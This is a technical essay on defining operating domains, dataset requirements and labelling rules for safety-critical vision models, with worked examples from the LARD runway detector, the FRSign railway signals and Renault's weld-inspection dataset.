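The runway detector is the first of three stages in a system that calculates an aircraft's position from images taken by a camera in its nose. The detector is a neural network that draws a box around the runway. The second stage crops the image to that box and finds the runway's four corners, and the third uses conventional geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude. Cappi and colleagues define the domain of the whole system first and then work down to the detector.

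They describe a landing with six parameters, three for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude, each limited to a range. Any combination within those ranges belongs to the *generic landing approach cone*. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) had defined the same cone for the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset, an open collection of mostly synthetic images of runways seen from landing aircraft. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised both the dataset and the cone.

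| Parameter | Original cone | LARD 2.0 cone |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the distance | Aiming point | Threshold |
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 to 5,556 m) | 280 to 6,000 m |
| Lateral path angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | −1.8° to −5.2° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | ±10° | ±24°, or ±18.5° within 2,500 m |
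| Roll | ±10° | ±30° beyond 4,500 m, ±15° down to 2,500 m, then ±10° |

The *threshold* is the line at the start of the landing surface. The *aiming point*, which the pilot steers for, lies 300 m beyond it between two large painted rectangles. The original cone is about 780 m wide and 155 m high at 3 nautical miles, and about 20 m wide at its near end.

Bougacha and colleagues found that the original cone, and the way the generator sampled it, produced unrealistic landings. Its yaw and pitch ranges could exclude ordinary flying. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots in a 30-knot crosswind has to point about 12° into the wind, which is outside the original yaw range. Most airliners also fly the final approach with the nose slightly up, so a pitch range that stops at 0° suits a camera tilted downwards better than the aircraft itself. In the 2026 paper, which describes its cone as tighter, only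 the sideways limit and the near end were tightened. Every other range is as wide as before or wider.

### How the runway domain shrank

The first version of the domain requires the system to permit a landing whenever the aircraft is in the cone. Restated for the detector, this becomes the infinite set of images that a camera could record while landing on any of a very large number of runways. Cappi and colleagues call this version unexploitable, since nobody can check a dataset against it. They then add four restrictions, each for a different reason:

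- *The runway has a piano*, the row of stripes painted just beyond the threshold. Bougacha and colleagues, who keep this condition, use it to remove smaller runways with other types of marking.
- *The aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway.* Other runways may be visible. An object detector marks every runway it recognises, and without further information it can't tell which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use.
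- *The runway is fully visible.* The box must enclose the whole runway, and the dataset records each runway by its four corners, which become unreliable when something hides one of them.
- *The landing takes place in clear daylight without adverse weather.* The team generated its images with Google Earth Studio, an animation tool based on satellite imagery, which couldn't produce bad weather or realistic night scenes.

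The daylight restriction comes from the image-generation tool, not from landing itself or from what a detector can learn. Cappi and colleagues rightly pass it back to the system level, because the designers of the aircraft's other functions need to know there is no evidence that the detector works at night. They report that adding Microsoft Flight Simulator to their generator made the restriction obsolete. But LARD 2.0 still has it two years later, because some of its five image sources can't simulate night or bad weather and the authors wanted to compare all five.

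The single-runway restriction excludes a lot of traffic, since airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. It can also exclude an aircraft for only part of an approach. For example, suppose an aircraft is lined up with one of two parallel runways that are 300 m apart, with their aiming points level. Beyond about 4,300 m, the aircraft is also within 4° of the other runway, so it is in both cones and outside the domain. Closer in, it leaves the second cone and enters the domain, although it is still making the same landing. LARD 2.0 drops this restriction and labels each visible runway according to whether the aircraft is in that runway's cone.

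### From metres to pixels

The cone is the only part of the runway domain with exact numbers, so it is the easiest part to translate. A standard camera model takes a point $P$ in the world, such as a runway corner, and gives its pixel coordinates $(u, v)$:

$$s\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}=K\,(RP+t),\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}f&0&c_u\\0&f&c_v\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation $R$ and the shift $t$, together called the *extrinsic matrix*, express the point in coordinates centred on the camera. They depend on the aircraft's position, pitch, roll and yaw. The *intrinsic matrix* $K$ describes the camera itself, with a focal length $f$ in pixels and an image centre at $(c_u, c_v)$. The factor $s$ is the distance to the point along the camera's axis. For an object of width $W$ facing the camera at distance $D$, the width in the image is simply

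$$w=\frac{fW}{D}$$

Suppose the focal length is 2,000 pixels, which gives a field of view of about 63° across the 2,448-pixel width of the original LARD images. A runway 45 m wide then spans $2{,}000\times45/5{,}556\approx16$ pixels at 3 nautical miles and $2{,}000\times45/148\approx607$ pixels at 0.08 nautical miles. The detector therefore has to recognise a runway whose apparent width varies by a factor of almost 40.

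The same geometry determines which details are visible at long range. From 3 nautical miles on a 3° approach, a runway 3 km long occupies only about 40 rows of the image. The stripes of a standard piano are about 1.8 m wide and at least 30 m long, so at that distance each stripe is less than a pixel wide, and a row of 30 m stripes is less than a pixel high. The runway must have a piano to be in the domain, but images from the first part of the approach can't show whether it has one.

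When the runway is far away, small errors in the image also become large errors in position. If the corner-finding stage measures the distant runway as 14 pixels wide instead of 16, the calculated distance increases by about 800 m. Near the end of the approach, the same 2-pixel error changes it by only about half a metre. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the track.

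Attitude mainly determines where the runway appears in the image. With the wings level, the original ranges put the aiming point at most 500 pixels to either side of the centre, 200 above it or 130 below it. A 10° roll increases the vertical limit to about 300 pixels, in an image 2,648 pixels high. These limits are an image-level requirement, since a program can test any labelled image against them without knowing where the aircraft was.

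#### The near end of the cone

The domain is inconsistent because its third restriction requires the runway to be fully visible, which is impossible when the runway spans 607 pixels at the aiming point. Ducoffe and colleagues and Cappi and colleagues both measure distance to the aiming point, which is 300 m past the threshold. An aircraft 148 m from the aiming point has already flown 152 m beyond the threshold, so two of the runway's four corners are behind the camera.

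With the assumed camera pointing straight down the centreline, both near corners fit in the image only when the aircraft is at least 37 m short of the threshold, or about 0.18 nautical miles from the aiming point. The range as written therefore includes distances, from 0.08 to 0.18 nautical miles, at which no valid image exists. These have to come out of the domain, as does the case of an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet.

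LARD 2.0 avoids this by measuring distance from the threshold and stopping 280 m before it. Its images are smaller, 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, which gives a focal length of about 887 pixels. A runway 45 m wide then spans roughly 143 pixels at 280 m but fewer than 7 at 6,000 m. The image-level domain should therefore also include the camera and the image size, because two teams using the same cone could still give their models very different problems.

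#### What the image can't show

The projection from the world to the image cannot always be reversed. A 60 m runway at 4 nautical miles appears as wide in the image as a 45 m runway at 3, although the aircraft is in the cone in only one of the two cases. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) assume in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that the aircraft's other sensors supply the position and attitude used to check whether an input is in the cone. Using the values recorded with each image, they found that only 64 per cent of the LARD training images they examined were inside the cone.

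LARD 2.0 provides some evidence that a detector doesn't learn the boundary from examples either. Bougacha and colleagues define an *Extended ODD* for runways with at least one parameter beyond its normal range but within twice the limit. One detector they trained with only in-domain runways as targets still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this outer band of the test set. This is unsurprising, because a runway 3.1° off to the side looks almost the same as one 2.9° off. A system therefore can't rely on a missing detection to tell that the aircraft has left the cone.

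Weather is harder to translate into image properties than geometry is, because there is no equation for it. Cappi and colleagues suggest restating it as ranges and distributions of contrast and brightness, possibly different for each airport, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. They ask for a justification of each translation, which is certainly needed. Mist lowers contrast, but so do dusk and a dirty lens, so a dataset could cover the whole range of contrast without containing any misty images.

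### Cues a runway model should and shouldn't use

Geometry gives the position and size of the runway but not what makes it recognisable. For this, Cappi and colleagues ask experts which *concepts*, or visible elements, a person relies on, and sort them into four classes:

- *Primary* concepts are essential to the object. For a runway, they are its four-sided shape, a clear boundary with the ground around it, and its main markings.
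- *Secondary* concepts support the decision, but a runway may lack them. Examples are the control tower, parallel taxiways and parked aircraft.
- *Tertiary* concepts should make no difference. They include the colour of the vegetation and nearby mountains or water.
- *Quaternary* concepts show that the object is something else. Cars, traffic signs or a central divider indicate a motorway.

Experts can list most of these properties in advance, but the classes are most useful once a model has been trained. Engineers take a correct detection, apply an explanation method to estimate which parts or features of the image most influenced the output, and look those up in the list. If the model relied on the green of the surrounding grass, for example, it has a bias, even though it found the runway. It might find every runway in a test set from temperate countries and fail in a desert. Cappi and colleagues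 would change the training data or retrain the model.

The black tyre marks on a runway are a secondary cue. The team noticed that people use them, perhaps without realising it. A model may use them too, but it has to work without them because some runways have few marks. Engineers can test this by removing the marks from the images. Quaternary concepts come from the model's mistakes. For example, when it reports a motorway as a runway, the team records what should have ruled the motorway out.

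The definition of a primary concept is too strict. It implies that an object missing any one of them isn't a runway, yet at 3 nautical miles the piano is less than a pixel high. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that the list has to change with distance. From far away, a person relies on the overall shape, the most visible markings and perhaps the layout of the airport, and uses the piano and the runway number only when closer. Some secondary concepts therefore matter more at the distances where the primary ones disappear, and motorways are hardest to rule out there.

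The 2024 paper proposes the check on a model's cues but doesn't run it on a trained model. Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford University, ran a related test on a network that finds the runway's corners, using LARD 2.0 images from four sources. The network divides an image into 256 patches and represents each patch as a list of 384 numbers. An algorithm then approximates each list as a combination of at most eight patterns from a dictionary of 512. The researchers count a pattern as content if it occurs about equally often in images from all four sources, and as style, such as the colours of a particular satellite provider, if it is concentrated in one or two.

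On average, content patterns accounted for 82 per cent of the final layer's reliance. The examples the researchers displayed corresponded to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon. This is encouraging, but "content" here means only that a pattern is common to all the sources. The dividing line is the median, so half the patterns count as content whatever they depict. Grass beside the runway is a tertiary concept, but it appears in every source and could easily count as content. Valentin and colleagues give clear skies as an example of a shared feature that their test would misclassify. A high content score also does not guarantee accuracy. A second version of the network, which was not pretrained on other images, relied on content for 80 per cent but had a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

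### Following the light from a railway signal

Picard and colleagues worked on a system that reads the state of trackside light signals, as train drivers do now. They chose a camera to avoid costly changes to the infrastructure. The learned component receives one colour image and a box around the signal, and estimates which signal is showing. Signalling requires safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the strictest level for railways. Picard and colleagues equate this roughly with DAL A, which is well beyond the DAL C limit of the draft aviation standard.

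French railway signals carry a lot of information in a few lamps. *FRSign* (Harb, Rébéna and colleagues, 2020) presents more than 100,000 images of six types of signal panel, recorded from a driver's cab on lines near Paris. One type of panel can show up to 18 states. Two red lights mean a full stop, and a single red light is a less restrictive stop signal, so if a branch hides one of the two lamps, the image shows a valid but wrong signal. A steady green light means go and a flashing one means slow down to 160 km/h, but the two can't be told apart from a single image. The component in Picard and colleagues' design treats each image independently, so another part of the system has to compare images over time.

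The system also has to work in conditions that the runway team excluded. Trains must obey signals by day and night and in any weather, so engineers can't exclude images of signals in fog from the domain. The high-level requirements mention only a few of these conditions, and engineers have to find the rest.

One source of candidate properties is the experience of drivers, who know that speed and sudden changes in contrast make signals harder to read. Picard and colleagues include both, but warn that human experience is a poor guide to what affects a learned component. Speed may affect a camera much less than it affects a driver. Temperature, which a driver would hardly think of, may affect the camera more, for instance because a warm sensor produces noisier images.

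The engineers therefore analyse the whole *optical path*, from the light source to the sensor, and ask at each point what could change the light or the position of the signal in the image. Rain between the signal and the camera scatters light, and a low sun causes flare. The analysis also includes the mechanical links between the camera and the signal. The camera is fixed to the train, the train stands on the track, and the track and the signal both stand on the ground. A banked track tilts the signal in the image, and a vibrating camera blurs it. On the train that recorded FRSign, the path would also include the cab's windscreen, with its dirt and reflections.

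The CV-HAZOP checklist is a more detailed version of this idea. It divides computer vision into light sources, the medium the light passes through, the object, the observer and the algorithm. For each, it pairs properties with ways they can go wrong. Defocus blur, for example, is a change in the observer's focus. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) selects 954 of the checklist's 1,470 entries as relevant to changes in images, and illustrates its approach with eight types of change. An engineer is less likely to overlook a cause with such a list than with a drawing of the optical path, but has many more causes to turn into data or justify excluding.

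Neither version shows how much each cause matters. Picard and colleagues admit that relevance depends on the learning algorithm, which the team may not have chosen yet when it draws up the list. They mention the phase of the moon as a feature that the high-level specification is unlikely to include. It affects the light at night, but only testing can show whether it affects the component. They suggest refining the dataset's specification and the learning system together.

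### What each method finds and misses

The two methods mostly find different things. Tracing the path of the light leads engineers to raindrops, vibration and sensor noise, none of which appears among the runway concepts. The concept classes cover the motorway that resembles a runway, which tracing the light would miss because the image is sharp and correct. An applicant with a runway detector would need both methods, especially once the domain extends beyond clear daylight.

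Neither method settles which object the system should attend to. A signal can be clearly visible but apply to the neighbouring track, just as a parallel runway can be the wrong one to land on. Picard and colleagues give the component a box around the right signal, so another part of the system has to identify that signal first. Cappi and colleagues exclude positions in more than one cone from the domain, but someone still has to deal with those positions.

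Both analyses miss some image properties because these have no obvious counterpart in the world. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors of identical design on images from different sources, all generated for landings within the same cone. The detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source. They attribute this to the way X-Plane models runways and their textures. An expert asked what identifies a runway would not mention the texture of simulated tarmac, and that texture is not a disturbance between the runway and the lens. They found the problem only by training on one source and testing on another.

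Generic image statistics are one way to look for such properties without naming their cause. Dario and colleagues measure each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and quantity of edges. These are easy to compute for any image, but an engineer can't tell from an unusual value whether to suspect the weather, the camera or the simulator.

After training, explanation methods can help identify which image properties matter. Railway companies already use them on production-grade systems that recognise trackside signals, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, also applies them to FRSign and examines the white signal separately. If engineers find a cue that no expert listed, they have to decide whether it is a legitimate part of the signal's appearance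 or an accident of the railway lines where the images were recorded. They add a legitimate cue to the image-level domain and collect data in which it varies. If the cue is accidental, they change the data so that the model can no longer rely on it.

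## Writing the dataset requirements and the labelling rules

After listing the image properties that matter, a team has to turn them into requirements that a dataset can be checked against, and write rules for labelling the images. Aviation already regulates one kind of safety-critical data, the navigation databases that flight management computers use to guide aircraft. Picard and colleagues examined the standard for those databases, ED-76A in Europe and DO-200B in the United States, to see how much of it would work for training data.

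### What works for a navigation database

A company that supplies navigation data under ED-76A writes three sets of requirements. *Data-quality requirements* (DQRs) cover accuracy, resolution, traceability, timeliness, completeness, format and the level of confidence that nothing has corrupted the data. Data-processing requirements cover the procedure, staff competence, tools and cybersecurity. Quality-management requirements set out the reviews and audits that show whether the company has met the other two sets. ED-76A applies only to the handling of data between their origin and their use, so a surveyor's error in a runway's position could pass through every step uncorrected.

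Railways have a similar scheme for the data that configure signalling software. Under EN 50128, engineers follow a preparation plan to make these data complete, correct and compatible with each other. The standard highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and 4. Such proof is practical because the data are strictly structured. For example, a program can prove that the areas of a track layout form one connected network.

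Picard and colleagues consider the general approach sound for machine learning, but completeness doesn't carry over. For a navigation database, it can mean "every runway and taxiway at every airport in France", which anyone can check against a list. A team can't list every image a camera could record during a landing, so it has to replace strict completeness with a statistical criterion. Accuracy is also harder to specify. For an airport map, a team can work out how precise a runway's position must be from the required precision of the aircraft's trajectory and the algorithm that calculates that trajectory. In machine learning, the algorithm comes from the data, so nobody can calculate in advance how many images of wet runways it will need.

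### Three documents, written before the images exist

Picard and colleagues propose three documents. The first is a general standard for any dataset used in a critical system. Its first version had about 50 recommendations, and the version published as *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2021) has 44. Under these rules, a team must be able to restore any data it used for training or testing, trace every change to a user, and keep the test set secret until it has fully validated the model. Other recommendations are too vague to check. For instance, the recording equipment must be "as close as possible" to the equipment used in operation. This vagueness is acceptable in a general standard, as long as someone later defines "close" for each product.

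The second document, the *Dataset Requirement Specification*, sets the requirements for one dataset. Some of them come from the system's requirements. For example, a signal reader that must work day and night needs images over a stated range of light levels. Others come only from the general standard, such as the rule to avoid redundancy between sets like the training and test sets. Because the signal reader's images come from video, its specification has to prevent nearly identical frames from ending up in both.

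The third document, the *Dataset Verification Plan*, gives a procedure for checking each requirement. The procedure can be a program or a manual inspection. For a manual inspection, the plan also specifies how to sample the images, what skills the inspectors need and what counts as a pass. The team must write the plan before it collects any data, because a check may need information that isn't in the images. For example, checking the height of the sun requires the time and GPS position of each image.

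Renault's weld-inspection dataset lacks some of the metadata needed to check its images against the operating domain. *Renault Welding inspection*, published by the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, the successor to Confiance.ai, describes about 114,000 photographs of welds on vehicle bodies. The domain allows a weld to appear rotated by up to 10° in either direction. The metadata include measured brightness and blur, but they give rotation only for synthetic images, which the team made by altering real ones. Someone would have to measure the angles in the real photographs to check that they fall within the allowed range.

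Two other entries in Renault's domain need rewriting before anyone can verify them. The level of blur "can be variable", with no limit, so no photograph could fail. The brightness of an image must be between 60 and 140 lumens, but lumens measure the light a source gives off, and an image has only pixel values. Each file in the dataset has a cryptographic fingerprint, as the general standard recommends, which reveals any later alteration. But the description gives two different totals, 114,231 and 114,321, and its counts by resolution add up to 114,730, so a verification plan should include checking even simple counts.

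#### Who writes them

Picard and colleagues divide the work among three experts. The *application expert* knows how and where people will use the system, and is mainly responsible for making the data representative. The *acquisition-systems expert* knows how the camera, compression and other handling affect an image, and contributes heavily to the specification and the verification plan. The *machine-learning expert* is responsible for the split between training and test data, the size of the dataset and the consistency of the labels.

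Picard and colleagues call it bad practice to use off-the-shelf data or recording equipment, though this is common. The acquisition-systems expert would have many questions about the real images in LARD, the open runway dataset, because Ducoffe and colleagues took them from online videos of landings. The images vary in size and come with no description of the cameras.

#### Valid, complete and harmless

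The dataset requirements must meet three criteria. *Validity* means that every input-output pair agrees with the specification of the intended function. *Completeness* means that the data represent all foreseeable operating conditions, including those found by tracing the light from the signal to the camera. *Innocuity* means that the dataset specifies nothing beyond the intended function, unless the team shows that anything extra is harmless.

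Innocuity is the hardest to check, because the team has to look for things it never meant to include. The *Dataset Definition Standard* illustrates this with photographs of cats and dogs in which every cat is indoors beside a food bowl and every dog is outdoors against a green background. A model could learn to recognise bowls instead of cats. The bowls would be a legitimate cue if the task were to find animals that are eating, so a dataset's innocuity depends on the task.

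Every image in LARD contains a runway. This suits a detector that operates only inside the landing cone, but a test on these images can't show how often the detector reports a runway that isn't there. If the crew can switch the detector on before the runway comes into view, the dataset also needs images without a runway. The synthetic images carry a Google Earth Studio watermark that no real camera image has. Users of LARD are expected to remove it by cropping 300 rows of pixels from the top and bottom of each synthetic image.

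### Four requirements and how to word them

For the runway detector, Cappi and colleagues use four DQRs, with definitions based on the work towards ED-324:

- *Source suitability* is whether a source of data is appropriate for the task, and in particular whether it can supply data of the required quality.
- *Completeness* is the extent to which the dataset covers the domain, by stated criteria.
- *Representativeness* means that the dataset covers the full range of each domain parameter and that each parameter's distribution matches the specified one.
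- *Accuracy*, or correctness, is how faithful the data are to the real value. It also includes how ambiguous their representation is.

The team has to turn each of these qualities into a requirement with a measure and a limit. The examples below are for the runway detector and use invented numbers.

| Quality | Badly formed | Well formed |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The simulator shall produce realistic images. | For 200 real approach images with recorded aircraft position and attitude, the simulator shall place every runway corner within 2 pixels of its position in the real image. |
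| Completeness | The dataset shall cover a variety of airports and positions. | With the cone divided into 3 distance bands, 4 lateral bands and 4 vertical bands, each of the 48 cells shall contain at least 50 test images from at least 20 runways. |
| Representativeness | The images shall be representative of real landings. | In each 1° band of lateral path angle, the share of test images shall be within 2 percentage points of the share in one year of recorded approaches to the listed airports. |
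| Accuracy | Labels shall be accurate. | For 200 randomly chosen test runways, each stored corner shall be within 1 pixel of the point agreed by two annotators in images from beyond 4,500 m, and within 3 pixels in closer images. |

The badly formed completeness requirement is close to the one Cappi and colleagues wrote for LARD, which was to cover a variety of airports and a wide range of positions in the cone. Almost any large dataset would meet that requirement. The well-formed source requirement covers only geometry, so the team would need another requirement for light and texture. The accuracy requirement is stricter at long range because small errors in the image matter most there.

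The definition of representativeness only requires the data to match the *specified* distribution, so a team can pass by specifying whatever its generator produces. LARD 2.0, for example, draws each position and angle uniformly from its permitted range, so it would match a uniform specification very well, even though pilots try to stay near the middle of the cone. The well-formed example avoids this problem by using recorded approaches.

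Developers must also specify which set each requirement applies to. Under the *Dataset Definition Standard*, the images used to measure operational performance must occur in the proportions expected in service, but developers may over-represent difficult or critical cases in the training set. A requirement on the whole dataset would either forbid this in training or allow it in testing, which would distort the measured performance.

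The four qualities don't make a complete specification, because they leave out traceability, protection against alteration and the independence of the test set. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, a paper from the first year of Confiance.ai, found no consensus on which qualities a list should contain. They do offer a check, which is that every requirement the subsystem passes to the learned component should lead to a requirement on the model, the data or both.

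### What counts as a correct label

Mattioli and colleagues also suggest treating the data in supervised learning as detailed requirements for the component's behaviour. On this view, a wrong label is a wrong requirement, and a model that reproduces the label meets that requirement.

The *Dataset Definition Standard* defines an accurate label as one that agrees with the true value, but the true value can describe either the world or the image. Suppose a camera photographs a flashing green signal while the lamp is lit. An annotator who has watched the video would label it "flashing green", and one who has seen only that frame would label it "green". The first label is right about the signal, but the component receives single images and can't learn to produce that label, so the label should describe the lamps in the frame. The annotation rules must specify this, because the two annotators would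 otherwise disagree on every flashing signal.

A hidden lamp is more dangerous, for example when a branch covers one of two red lights. Labelling only what the image shows would teach the model to report the wrong signal, while labelling the real signal would train it to report a lamp that isn't visible. Labelling the signal "unreadable" is safer than either, provided that the annotator can tell that something is hidden.

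The general standard counts an annotation as biased when it depends on information outside the data, and it recommends giving images to annotators in random order. Random order keeps annotators from falling into a habit after many similar images in a row, but it also removes the neighbouring frames they need to recognise a flashing light.

### Four corners instead of an outline

Ducoffe and colleagues considered labelling runways by their contours, painted markings, corners or the horizon line, and chose the pixel coordinates of the four corners. Annotators can mark corners without knowing anything about the camera, which was essential for the online videos. Developers can also convert the corners into a box for a detector or a filled shape for a model that classifies each pixel. If the runway is flat and the lens doesn't distort it, the corners define its outline in the image exactly, so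 a hand-drawn mask would take longer without adding information.

Labelling a runway by its corners works badly when something hides part of it, because the annotator has to guess the position of any hidden corner. With a mask, the annotator can mark only the visible part. Cappi and colleagues report that no synthetic image in LARD has a hidden corner, although real images may, typically when the camera is inside the cockpit, so the problem is limited to the images that people had to label by hand.

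The detector itself outputs a box, so the team also has to define an acceptable box. Cappi and colleagues require it to contain the whole runway with a margin of "x pixels" on each side, but they don't give a value for x. The value should depend on the next stage, which can find only the runway corners inside the box. The usual measure of a box, *intersection over union*, divides the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes by the total area they cover, so it doesn't test whether the predicted box contains the whole runway. For a distant runway 16 pixels wide and 40 high, a box of the right size but 2 pixels too far to one side scores 0.78. It would pass the many tests that accept anything above 0.5, even though it leaves out a corner of the runway.

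### Labels calculated from geometry

Marking corners by hand is slow, and Ducoffe and colleagues did it for only 103 real images. For synthetic images, they store the geographic coordinates of each runway's corners once, and a program projects them into each image of that runway. The original training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, so each set of coordinates labels about 450 images on average.

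According to Cappi and colleagues, automatic projection "directly satisfies the requirement for label accuracy". This is true only if the coordinates are right and the generator draws the runway at those coordinates. Neither condition was guaranteed when Bougacha and colleagues expanded LARD to five image sources. They started from an open database of runway corners at airports worldwide. It was nearly as complete as a navigation database needs to be, but its positions were usually wrong by a few metres, which made it too inaccurate for labelling. Repainted markings and misaligned satellite images could make the error larger, and the same coordinates could fall in slightly different places in each source.

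With the LARD 2.0 camera, a runway corner placed 3 m too far to one side is only 0.4 pixels out at 6,000 m but about 9.5 pixels out at 280 m, so a check that used only distant images would miss the error. The error also recurs in every image of that runway, so inspecting 1,000 images of 32 runways tests only 32 sets of coordinates. Inspectors should therefore sample by runway first and then by image.

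Bougacha and colleagues corrected the coordinates separately for each source:

1. They placed a virtual camera above each runway threshold, pointing straight down and aligned with the runway.
2. They reviewed the pictures by hand and discarded those with no visible runway or without the required threshold markings.
3. They marked the piano stripes in 500 pictures and trained a detector to find them in the rest. The two bottom corners of each detected box served as the corners of the runway.
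4. They converted these points back to latitude and longitude.

This procedure makes the definition of a corner important. Under international airport standards, the stripes begin about 6 m beyond the threshold and may stop up to 3 m short of the runway's edge. Unless the annotators extended their boxes, the bottom corners mark where the paint ends, and the tarmac continues beyond them. Corners could be defined by either the paint or the tarmac, but the stage that calculates the aircraft's position must use the same definition as the labels.

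The labels now also depend on another learned model. The *Dataset Definition Standard* allows automatic labelling if the team checks the whole process, including how it handles ambiguous images. For LARD 2.0, this would mean marking corners by hand in a sample of the finished approach images from each source and comparing these with the calculated corners.

Cleaning a dataset can also change what it covers. Bougacha and colleagues planned roughly 30,000 images per source but kept about 110,000 in total, around a quarter fewer than planned. They rightly rejected images that would have placed the aircraft inside a hillside. They also rejected images with heavily degraded or missing markings. If poor satellite imagery caused the damage, nothing is lost, but if the runway paint was worn, the cleaned dataset no longer covers a condition that aircraft will meet. The team should record the reason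 for each rejection so that it can recheck completeness afterwards.

#### Which runways to label

LARD 2.0 labels each runway by whether the aircraft is inside that runway's cone, so a label near the boundary can change if another source places the runway a few metres away. The aircraft's roll and pitch also change its yaw relative to the runway when the generator combines the rotations. Bougacha and colleagues therefore added tolerance margins and the Extended ODD label for runways just outside the domain.

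The choice of labels alone changed which of two detectors scored better. One detector was trained only on runways inside the domain, and the other also on runways just outside it. The table gives their mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds labelled runways with well-placed boxes and lower when it makes false detections.

| Runways that count as correct | Trained on in-domain runways | Also trained on those just outside |
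|---|---|---|
| In-domain only | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| In-domain and just outside | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| In-domain, plus whichever outside runways give the best score | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The images and detections were the same in all three rows. An applicant that saw such results before choosing its labelling rule could pick the rule that gave the best result, so the rule has to be in the specification before testing begins.

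### Ambiguity and agreement between annotators

Glare, obstructions or unclear boundaries make some images hard for even an expert to label. Under the *Dataset Definition Standard*, experts identify these cases and write down how to handle them, preferably by labelling them manually. They also approve the labelling instructions and check a representative sample of the labels. Each label must be traceable to the person who made it, so that the team can find and correct habits particular to one annotator.

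Renault's dataset records whether an "expert" or an "operator" labelled each weld, but not which person. Each photograph has only one class, so the metadata can't show how often an expert would overrule an operator. To measure that, both would have to label the same photographs without seeing each other's answers.

The percentage of matching answers would be misleading here, because only 1.4 per cent of the welds are defective. Two people who each marked 1.4 per cent of the photographs as defective at random would agree on 97.2 per cent of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

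$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two inspectors who agreed on 99 per cent of these welds would have a kappa of only about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For runway corners, the distance in pixels between two annotators' marks is a more useful measure.

The rarity of defects also makes it hard to follow the recommendation to make a specific check whenever a series of images has the same label. An inspector sees about 70 good welds for every bad one, so nearly the whole dataset would need the check. The team could instead mix photographs of known defects into the inspector's work and count how many the inspector misses.

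### How much label errors matter

Training can tolerate some random label errors. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) reports that introducing random errors into 5 per cent of the labels in an industrial-inspection dataset reduced the model's average precision by only 0.006. Three experts also re-annotated 6,000 automatically labelled images from 29 kinds of scene. A test for differences in label quality between scenes gave a p-value of 0.12. This means the test didn't detect a systematic difference, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that there was none.

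The type of error matters more than the overall rate. *Impact of annotation quality on model performance* compared eight kinds of poor annotation in weld-defect detection. Misplaced boxes harmed performance much more than wrong categories, because they reduced both the share of defects found and the share of detections that were right. A runway detector has only one category, so its labels are mainly at risk of misplaced boxes, the more harmful error. Errors in calculated corners are also not random, since they recur in every image of the same runway, and the 0.006 figure is of little use in that case.

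Errors in the test set are even worse for a certification argument, because they distort a model's measured performance however well it was trained. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, 2024) shows a test image from the widely used Pascal VOC collection in which only two of the visible boats have labels, so a detector that finds another boat gets a lower score.

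For Renault, the critical error is passing a defective weld as good, which the system must never do. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the welds labelled good are defective. About 113 photographs would then be mislabelled, compared with roughly 1,600 labelled as defective, so about 7 per cent of all the real defects would have the wrong label. If a model passed all 113 as good, the evaluation would count those answers as correct. The public competition on these data, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, had only 500 defective welds among 22,851 images, so a few wrong labels could noticeably change the measured rate of missed defects. The requirement should therefore set separate limits for defects labelled as good and good welds labelled as defective.

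### Finding and correcting the errors

Checking every label takes a lot of work, so teams commonly recheck only the images on which the model performs worst. The *Dataset Definition Standard* describes this practice and notes that it assumes most labels are correct. Reviewers find the wrong labels that lowered the model's score but miss those the model has learned to reproduce, so the measured performance tends to rise with each correction. An unbiased error rate has to come from a random sample.

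People still need to confirm the label errors that automatic searches flag. *Wake Vision* (2024), which presents an image dataset for very small devices, used a method called Confident Learning to look for wrong labels in 18,582 validation images. The method flagged 632, of which only 81 were real errors. *Wake Vision* concluded that people couldn't be removed from the process, and later replaced these corrections with manual ones made through a crowdsourcing platform.

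Confiance.ai provided two open-source tools for this work. One is Pixano, an annotation tool from the CEA's List institute. According to CEA List, annotators can use it to draw boxes, polygons and pixel masks, and to carry labels through a video from one key frame to the next. This saves time, but an error in a key frame can spread to the frames that follow, and a signal may change state between key frames.

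DebiAI, from IRT SystemX, helps engineers look for bias in a dataset and compare models. IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* presents it with a guide to controlling annotation quality. Engineers can use the tool and the guide to select data of interest, then view and correct it. IRT SystemX's *Valeo* page describes a trial on WoodScape, a set of driving images from four fisheye cameras, in which the programme used DebiAI to find annotation errors and send them to the project's annotation tool. The page doesn't give the number of errors or how many the engineers missed, so the trial shows that the process works but not how accurate the corrected labels are.

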